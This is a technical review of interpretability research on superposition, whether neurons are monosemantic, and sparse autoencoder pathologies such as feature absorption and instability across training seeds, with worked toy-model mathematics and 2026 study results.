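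Balsam calls the new picture a generalisation of the linear hypothesis, not a repudiation, and says the defensible version is that features are linearly decodable. Olah also thinks the hypothesis survives, but he keeps a different part of it, addition and scaling. Linear decodability would not justify the decoder, because a probe could succeed on a representation that is not a sum of features, and it can also fail on one that is. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, notes that transformers can in principle recover features by repeated correction, including features packed too densely for a single-step encoder. Vompa proposes an encoder that corrects its first estimate several times, while the decoder still adds up directions.

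Lee and colleagues want to make the hypothesis falsifiable, and they also base their definition on readability. They require anyone who calls a feature linear to name the model, layer, feature and data, and to show that a linear map recovers the feature with an error below a stated limit. These requirements would stop researchers from citing a result about gender in the last layer to support a method applied to another feature in a middle layer. They treat whether the model uses the feature as a separate question. But by this definition the weekday circle is linear, because seven linear probes, one pointing at each day, identify every day correctly. The same survey lists circular weekdays among the counterexamples. Justifying the decoder also requires a claim about how features combine, which testing them one at a time does not establish.

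That claim is that the network adds feature vectors together, and none of this evidence refutes it for language models. The circle, the rhyme curve and the subspace for months are all compatible with vectors that the network adds to whatever else it represents. When Dalili and Mahdavi subtracted the average activation for each surrounding sentence, the days and months still formed rings in their plots. This mildly supports addition, because the rings should remain if the sentence contributes a separate term. If the plane of the weekday circle tilted with the topic of the sentence, or if language models stored much of their information in onion representations, that would count against addition and therefore against the decoder itself, whatever the shape of its units.

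The claim that activation vectors are sums of features becomes empty if the features' subspaces can be any size, just as the claim of sparsity becomes empty at a very high L0. A single group with 768 directions would reconstruct every activation vector of GPT-2 Small perfectly and explain nothing; groups of six directions are far smaller. The revised claim must therefore be that each activation vector is a sum of a few features with a few dimensions each. It also needs an independent way to count those dimensions, and the artificial data suggest that group autoencoders do not yet provide one.

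## Do networks hold more features than neurons?

Researchers build dictionaries with more latents than the layer has dimensions because they believe in superposition. They have three very different kinds of evidence for it. Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in tiny networks. Mathematicians can prove that a space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. In real networks, many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, which is what first led researchers to look for superposition. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that most neurons do have one main meaning, and that poor tools and older network designs had hidden it.

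### A network with too little room

The toy network in *Toy Models of Superposition* has to squeeze $n$ features through an activation vector with only $m$ entries and then recover them:

$$\mathbf{h}=W\mathbf{x},\qquad \mathbf{x}'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$$

Entry $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores it. The network reads each feature with the same direction, adds a learned bias $b_i$, and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the error

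$$L=\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance that the researchers gave to feature $i$. In the artificial training data, each feature is absent with probability $S$ and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

Without the ReLU, the network never uses superposition. It stores the $m$ most important features at right angles and does not represent the rest, much as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, it does the same when most features are present most of the time. As $S$ rises and features become rarer, it begins to store extra features in overlapping directions. In a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features overlapped first, initially in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions.

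Elhage and colleagues explain this by splitting the error according to how many features are present. When $S$ is close to 1, nearly every input contains one feature or none. With one feature present, a direction that overlaps negatively with it gets a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero, so it adds no error. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. Interference therefore causes errors mainly when several features are present, which sparsity makes rare.

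The switch to superposition is abrupt, as the smallest case shows. Suppose two features have to share one dimension. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each has strength 1 with probability $p$, that there is no bias, and that the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I \le 1$.

- If the network ignores the second feature, it makes an error whenever that feature is present. The average cost is $Ip$.
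- If it stores the features as 1 and −1, it reads either one correctly when it occurs alone. When both occur they cancel, and the network misses both. The average cost is $(1+I)p^2$.

Superposition is therefore better when $p<I/(1+I)$. For equally important features, the boundary is at ½. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, it has to be present less than one time in eleven. At the boundary, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they found it both in calculations of this kind and in networks they trained with many combinations of importance and sparsity.

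### Five features in two dimensions

With two dimensions and five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the trained network arranges its feature directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and non-neighbouring ones are 144° apart. In the earlier example with three directions, all the overlaps were negative, so the ReLU alone removed them. Neighbours in a pentagon overlap positively, so the network also needs a bias to remove those overlaps.

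Give every direction the same squared length $r^2$ and every reading the same bias $b$. If one feature is present with strength 1, its own reading should be 1 and its neighbours' readings should be 0:

$$r^2+b=1,\qquad r^2\cos 72^\circ+b=0 .$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $r^2=1/(1-\cos 72^\circ)\approx 1.447$, so $b\approx-0.447$. The two features on the far side get a reading of about $-1.171-0.447$, which the ReLU turns into zero. The network therefore recovers the single feature exactly, even though it has five features in only two dimensions.

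Number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon. Different combinations then give these readings:

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active together, the network identifies both but outputs values that are too high. When the two are not neighbours, it outputs zero for both and 0.447 for the feature between them, which is absent. The network also understates weak features. For a single active feature of strength 0.5, it outputs only 0.28, and for one weaker than 0.31 it outputs zero.

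Storing all five features in a pentagon gives a lower error than storing only two when features rarely coincide. If features of strength 1 are each present 5% of the time, the pentagon's average squared error is about 0.03, compared with about 0.14 for a network that stores two features perfectly and always guesses the average for the other three. If each feature is present half the time, the pentagon's error is 1.5 and the two-feature network's is 0.75.

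Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. In the pentagon, each feature gets ⅖. In a larger network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at values such as ½ (opposite pairs), ⅔ (triangles) and ¾ (tetrahedra). They thought this geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to their toy model.

Only a limited part of this result carries over to language models. By design, the experiment had more features than dimensions, the features were sparse, and the network was penalized for every feature it failed to recover. Under those conditions superposition is the best solution, and ordinary training finds it. The experiment can't show whether the conditions hold in a language model, or in which part of one.

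### How many features can fit?

Features can interfere much less in a space with thousands of dimensions than they do in a pentagon. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016, so one feature barely disturbs the reading of another. But when many features are present at once, the small disturbances add up and become a problem.

Suppose a network represents $m$ features as directions in $d$ dimensions, and at most $k$ are present on any token. If no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$, the total interference when reading one feature is at most about $k\mu$. With random directions, the largest overlap is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{(\log m)/d}$, so $d$ must grow in proportion to $k^2\log m$ to keep the interference below a fixed limit.

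Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that this many dimensions are enough for linear accessibility, meaning that a linear probe can read every feature. They also proved that linear accessibility requires at least on the order of $k^2\log(m/k)/\log k$ dimensions, so no arrangement of the features can do much better. Older results from compressed sensing show that about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions suffice if the network can use any method, however complicated, to recover the features.

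For a million features with 200 present at a time (about the L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favoured for Gemma-2-2b), the compressed sensing formula gives 1,700 dimensions, the lower bound for linear probes gives 64,000, and the random arrangement needs 550,000. These figures leave out constant factors, which could change them a good deal, so they are a guide to growth and not a requirement for any particular model. Doubling the number of features in the network raises the required dimensions only slightly, while doubling the number present at once roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear probes need.

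The square of $k$ comes from requiring the probes to work for every possible combination of features. In a typical combination, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so if occasional failures are acceptable, the requirement falls to something closer to $k\log m$. A language model could therefore plausibly hold many more features than dimensions, as long as it still works despite occasional errors like the one in the pentagon.

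Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore at MIT found some evidence in real models, as The Decoder reports in *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. They examined the output layers of four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each layer has one vector for every token in the vocabulary, so it has tens of thousands of vectors in a few thousand dimensions. All the tokens had vectors of their own, although a model could have represented only the common ones. The overlaps between vectors shrank in proportion to one over the model's width, as the group's theory predicted.

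This is good evidence for one end of the residual stream, where researchers have a complete list of the things to represent, the vocabulary. Nobody has such a list for the middle layers. A token's output vector is also less interesting than a feature like "reference to a court case", and evidence about one doesn't automatically extend to the other.

### A polysemantic neuron is not superposition

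The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition, which concerns how many features a layer represents, from polysemanticity, which concerns whether a short description fits a single neuron. People often treat the two as the same phenomenon.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Consider two neurons and two features. If the first feature adds (2, 1) to the neurons' activations and the second adds (1, 2), both neurons respond to both features and may look polysemantic. But there are only two features in two dimensions, and doubling the first neuron's activation, subtracting the second's, and dividing by three recovers the first feature exactly. Bricken and colleagues' on-off neuron, which did better by responding to two inputs, was another example.

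The implication is stronger in the other direction, from superposition to shared neurons. Every feature in a layer has to affect at least one neuron, so if no neuron responded to more than one feature, there could be no more features than neurons. A layer in superposition has more features than neurons, so at least one of its neurons must respond to more than one feature.

This needs two qualifications. First, the features that share a neuron could be related, such as vans, taxis and estate cars, and then most people would say the neuron has one meaning. Second, "responded" has to include weak responses. A feature of strength 1 spread evenly over 100 neurons changes each of them by only 0.1, which is easy to miss when looking only at what makes a neuron respond most. Much of the dispute of 2026 concerns one of these qualifications.

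### The case for neurons in 2026

Some of the evidence comes from circuits, the sets of units that together produce a particular output. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. They also traced a two-step question, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital, and found small groups of neurons that handled each step. Autoencoders had seemed necessary for finding circuits this small. But a neuron with a clear role in one task may have other roles in other tasks, so these results do not show how many features share a neuron.

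Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October, drew wide attention with a far more general claim, that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition from the start. He had helped to produce that evidence as a co-author of the work on the image classifier InceptionV1 that introduced the idea to many people. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability and published the essay on its own site. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February. The company benefits if people believe the findings, which is no reason to dismiss them, but outside checks have only begun.

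Cammarata revisits two famous examples. In one, a car feature seemed to be spread over a set of dog neurons, and he and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the feature there for later use. Such storage is useful only if later neurons read the dog neurons together to recover the car feature. He now reports that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure this would require. This is his best argument because it concerns how the network uses its neurons and doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what counts as a single meaning.

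The other example is the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars, which he now describes as a detector of pointed, V-shaped outlines. One can always invent a link between two things after the fact, so the value of this reading lies in its further implication that the neuron should respond to other pointed things and not to round ones. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay specifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

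InceptionV1's last layer, where hardly any neuron made sense, needed a different explanation. Cammarata blames the network's design. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had one neuron for cars in general where the large ones had several for particular kinds of car. They did not show the mixing of unrelated things that superposition would predict in a network with too few neurons for its features.

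The neuron that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer language model is harder to fit into this picture. With only 512 neurons, the model certainly had limited capacity, but this neuron responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text, which do not look like one coarse concept. Perhaps an unusual design explains it, as with InceptionV1, but someone would have to retrain the model to show that.

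Cammarata audited the language model Qwen3-32B. In many current models a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each sign as a separate *pole*. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks most of the remaining oddities come from *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

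Cammarata's project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, but the newsletter post *I Can See Everything* warns that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. The 2023 figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata has gone back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. The tools and the standard have still both changed. The sampling error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points, so almost all the uncertainty comes from judging what counts as one meaning.

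Goodfire also published a more technical companion paper on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on every token raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by circuit, according to which earlier neurons had driven it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. This method tests whether the neuron plays the same role each time, which is a better question than whether its inputs look alike to a person. They grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

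Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, and a description that omitted a rare second meaning would score almost as well. In a harder test, the researchers removed the neuron and put back activations simulated from the description alone. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the restorable damage.

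Researchers outside Goodfire have reached similar conclusions by studying what neurons output instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John".

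An MLP neuron can add only one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. If two unrelated features shared a neuron, its vector would presumably have to contain something of both, and the neuron would add both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts together in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, but these neurons mostly stand for things related to the fact.

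Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests neurons selected by an AI agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. These results show that the neurons are useful, but not whether they also represent other features.

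### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, his reason is that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The neuron for "iy" doesn't have one meaning if a single description must cover everything it responds to, because "iy" and "do it yourself" share neither letters nor sense. A looser standard, which only requires that each response grew out of an earlier one, would count it as having one meaning. But almost any two concepts can be linked by enough small steps, so the looser standard risks giving nearly every neuron one meaning by definition. Cammarata admits that his percentages depend on thresholds, and he doesn't think the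 exact figure matters much. He cares more about why things share a neuron.

The two accounts make different predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition, a network puts two features on one neuron because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere, as would be the case with cat faces and car fronts. Under recursive generalization, it puts them together because they are related, and related things often turn up in the same text or picture. Researchers could compare how often things that share a neuron occur together with how often random pairs do. They could also mix examples from two random neurons and see how often a human or AI rater finds a convincing theme. If raters found one most of the time, a figure of 90% would mean very little.

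Counting poles separately can also hide superposition. Suppose a neuron's positive pole responds to cooking and its negative pole to tax law. The audit would record two clean poles. But Elhage and colleagues' network learned this same arrangement to store two features in one dimension, one as 1 and the other as −1. A layer full of such neurons would hold twice as many features as neurons, yet all of its poles would be clean. To know whether a layer is in superposition, one would also need to know how often a neuron's two poles are related.

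Extra features could also be present in weak activations. I think Tigges and colleagues' deletion experiment is decent evidence that the model does not rely heavily on those activations.

It is weaker evidence about rare features, because the loss is averaged over all tokens and a feature that matters on one token in a million hardly affects the average. If the network kept thousands of rare features in weak activations, a 2.9% rise in loss could easily include the effect of removing most of them.

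inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the deletion experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Larger models need a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But they have so many more neurons that the number they need still rises:

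| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's own test model also looks less sparse when one counts the expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With it included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity seems to come from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on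 Goodfire's model.

If a token needs 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model, that is about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, and nobody can read an explanation with that many parts. Autoencoders commonly describe a layer with about a hundred latents, although their reconstructions introduce errors of their own. Despite its title, the study does not test whether each neuron has one meaning, because all 286,000 neurons could be perfectly clear.

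Hindustan Times reports a related worry from Nanda, that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In Nanda's joking example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. If later layers respond to particular combinations of neurons as units, those combinations are features too, and a list of single neurons will leave them out.

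### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear where superposition is supposed to occur. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained model uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites counts of MLP components from parameter decomposition. Her claim covers only models close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity does not need to compress anything.

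The pentagon already has this structure. Its two-entry vector $\mathbf{h}$ has no activation function, so it resembles a residual stream, and it holds five features in superposition. The five output units that read it have a ReLU and a bias, as neurons do, and each represents one feature. They remove the interference by ignoring anything below a threshold. Single-feature neurons can therefore coexist with a residual stream in superposition, which can supply more of them than it has dimensions.

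Real models have many more neurons than residual stream dimensions. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 307,200 neurons, which all write into a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. If each neuron wrote in a different direction, there would be 192 directions for every dimension. The model could avoid superposition only if its neurons shared about 1,600 independent directions. So if Cammarata is right that most neurons have a meaning of their own, the residual stream is very probably in superposition.

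Linsefors's negative claim about neurons is less secure. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that computed absolute values while in superposition, so neurons can, at least in principle, compute with more features than there are neurons. Whether language models benefit from this is an empirical question, and her argument from noise depends on how much error a model can tolerate from layer to layer.

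The 2026 challenge changes little for autoencoders on the residual stream. The stream has no neurons to use instead, and one would want a dictionary with more directions than the stream has dimensions. The largest dictionaries, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, are of this kind. The evidence about neurons also doesn't bear directly on autoencoders for the output of attention heads.

The case for an autoencoder trained on MLP neurons, like that of Bricken and colleagues, is weaker. If the neurons are clean, most of its latents should each match a single neuron, and the extra latents should mostly split a neuron's meaning into finer ones. Bricken and colleagues found the opposite in their small model, where no single neuron behaved like the latent for Arabic script. Repeating the comparison on a current model, using the same tools to describe neurons and latents and rating the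 descriptions blind, would show whether that result still holds.

The output of an MLP is a mixed case because it is in the coordinates of the residual stream but is also a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron. These vectors already form a dictionary, with 6,400 directions for 1,600 dimensions in GPT-2 XL, so the claim that neurons are unreadable no longer justifies training another one. The remaining justification is brevity, since a few dozen latents might describe the output in place of several thousand neurons, if a person can recognise what each latent means.

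## Does sparsity lead to units with one meaning?

Researchers expect latents to be meaningful, although the training loss does not ask for it, because of an argument that they seldom spell out:

1. Only a few of a network's features are present on any token.
2. A dictionary made of those features can therefore reconstruct each activation vector with few active latents.
3. So if training finds the dictionary that needs the fewest active latents, those latents will match the features.

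The step from 2 to 3 is the doubtful one. The network's features may give a sparse code while some other dictionary gives an even sparser one. Even if the latents matched the network's features perfectly, a person might not be able to recognise what each latent represents, as Smith's example of a loop counter showed.

### When is the sparsest code the right one?

Sparse coding theory supplies conditions under which step 3 holds. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, set out a recent version. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ feature directions, taken from a stock of $M$. Two further conditions do most of the work:

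- *Different codes must give different vectors.* If two codes with $K$ active latents each produced the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of up to $2K$ directions that cancels out. The theory excludes dictionaries in which any such combination cancels or nearly cancels.
- *The features must occur in every combination.* Every set of $K$ features has to appear together on some input, and the strengths within each set have to vary instead of keeping fixed proportions.

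Earlier theorems showed that, with data this rich, only one dictionary with $M$ latents and $K$ active can reconstruct every vector. Peng and colleagues prove that no acceptable dictionary of any size can work with fewer than $K$ active latents, and that one with fewer than $M$ latents must sometimes use at least $2K$. Their result does not rule out other dictionaries with more latents than there are features.

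The condition on strengths determines when a dictionary can use fewer active latents by merging features. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, a dictionary with one latent per combination, such as "blue square", needs one active latent where the true directions need two. This works as long as blue and square always have the same relative strength. If the network can represent a strong blue with a faint square, a single "blue square" direction can't reproduce that combination.

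Language data can't contain every combination of features. Choosing ten from only 1,000 features gives about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, while Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens. The absence of many of these combinations may do no harm. Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result, which they call the *recovery principle*, for dictionaries that are too small and only roughly accurate. These dictionaries still contain the most common features if L0 is right and each feature in any pair sometimes occurs without the other.

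Language systematically violates even this weaker condition. A text about John Coltrane is also about jazz, and a text about jazz is also about music. The word "short" always begins with S.

### How one latent absorbs another feature

We call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. Let their directions be the perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, and let each feature have strength 1 whenever it is present. The parent can occur alone, but the child always occurs with its parent. The network therefore produces $\mathbf{p}$ on some tokens and $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ on others, but never $\mathbf{c}$ alone.

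A faithful dictionary has one latent for $\mathbf{p}$ and one for $\mathbf{c}$. When both features are present, both latents have an activation of 1, so the number of active latents is 2 and the L1 sum is also 2. Now replace the child's direction with a merged one:

$$\mathbf{d}=\frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt2}$$

This latent reconstructs $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ by itself with an activation of $\sqrt2$, so the L1 sum is about 1.41. When the parent is alone, both dictionaries use the parent's latent and have the same sparsity penalty. Both also reconstruct every vector perfectly, so the reconstruction error favors neither dictionary, and the sparsity penalty favors the unfaithful one.

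The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the parent's latent has encoder weights $\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c}$, its activation is 1 when the parent is alone and 0 when the child is there too. Training can also get there gradually. Suppose the child's latent takes over only a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction. The L1 sum on tokens with both features is then

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

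which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. So every small step towards the merged dictionary lowers the loss.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* and proved a version of the result above. They also produced the effect by training an autoencoder with four latents on artificial data with four features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped responding to tokens that contained both.

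At those frequencies, the parent and child add an average of 0.30 per token to the loss in the faithful dictionary and 0.27 in the merged one. The reduction is small, but no other term in the loss offsets it.

The features don't have to fit the pattern perfectly. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the activation of the parent's latent still dropped to 0.67 on tokens with both. When the parent's strength varied slightly, its latent stayed weakly active at 0.22 on tokens where both features had full strength, and switched off on a token where the parent's strength was 0.75.

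The mixtures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found at a low L0 are a different problem, because those mixtures reduced the reconstruction error, whereas the error in the derivation above is always zero.

### Which words begin with S?

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letters of words, because nobody could dispute which letter a word starts with. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name first letters and trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at the word's token. In each Gemma Scope autoencoder, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each letter's probe.

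They judged these latents by precision, the share of activating tokens that begin with the letter, and recall, the share of words beginning with that letter that activate the latent. No autoencoder did as well as the probes on F1, which combines the two. The latents tended to have high precision and low recall at a low L0, and the reverse at a high L0.

In one layer-3 autoencoder, a latent for words beginning with S reached an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short". A separate latent for "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens was active instead, and it also represented the first letter. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Deleting this latent damaged the model's spelling of the word far more than deleting any other latent, but had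 no significant effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it.

Anyone who looked only at text that activates the main latent would see words beginning with S and conclude that the latent has a single meaning. They would have to look at text where the latent is inactive to discover the mistake. If a safety monitor relies on a latent for deception, an active latent is therefore some evidence of deception, but an inactive one is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a more specific latent may have absorbed the case.

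Chanin and colleagues also defined an absorption rate, the share of the probe's correctly classified words that show absorption. A word counts if all the letter's main latents are inactive and one other latent, which contains part of the probe's direction, clearly has the largest effect on the spelling. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0.

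The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakened. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, dropped the deletion step for this reason and instead compares the latents' contributions along the probe's direction.

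First letters may be an extreme case. A word's spelling determines its first letter, so the child never occurs without its parent, and the parent probably varies little in strength. A topic such as music is vaguer. Dalili and Mahdavi have extended the test to families of concepts, but most of what researchers know about absorption still comes from studies of spelling.

### Splitting, missing latents and compositions

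Absorption is easy to confuse with *feature splitting*, in which a latent from a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for capital and lower-case L in one autoencoder. They detected splitting by training a probe on a few latents at a time and checking whether an additional latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

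A clean split does little harm, because someone who finds both latents can combine them. With absorption, they would also have to find the latent for "short" and every other exception.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether larger dictionaries approach some final set of units. They call a set *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be broken into smaller ones). They tested completeness by *stitching*, moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measuring how the reconstruction error changed. They mainly used eight autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

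Some latents reduced the error when added to the smaller dictionary, which suggests that it had lacked what they represent. Others increased the error because the smaller dictionary already had a similar latent, so the same thing was represented twice. A threshold of 0.7 on the cosine similarity with the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary separated the two kinds fairly well. In the second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents fell below this threshold and so counted as new, including one for the phrase "make sure".

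This result does not count against the argument from sparsity. If GPT-2 has many thousands of features, a dictionary of 768 latents has to leave most of them out.

The test of atomicity is more damaging. Leask and colleagues trained a much smaller autoencoder to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of another autoencoder. This *meta-autoencoder* had 2,304 latents, about four of them active for each direction. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The last part looks very much like an absorbed first-letter feature.

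In a test of the decompositions, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts and had to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder with about as many latents as there were parts, so the larger dictionary had apparently combined things that a smaller one represents separately.

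However, the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the missing 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists whose names begin with E. A network might also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction is close to those for Germany and science simply because they are related. The decomposition shows that the latent's direction has meaningful parts, but it doesn't establish that the network builds its representation of Einstein from them.

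### Training the same autoencoder twice

The dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns depends on the random seed used to start training, as well as on the data and the loss. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in this seed. With 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, just 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They found similar disagreement in several layers of three language models. They regard a dictionary as a practically useful way to divide up activation space, not a universal list of what the model uses.

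Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the disagreement one latent at a time. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same activations in the same order. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. They also compared other designs:

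| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |

These figures look better than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported, but the model, the site and the dictionary size all differ. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the latents in the main setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

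Unstable latents are also less important. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and they respond more often to fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely they activate, and this still harmed the reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than deleting the stable ones did.

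The researchers then tested whether the runs represent different things or represent the same things but divide them differently among latents. They found the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents, and these directions accounted for the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as for that run's own. The subspace was therefore reproducible even though the individual latents were not.

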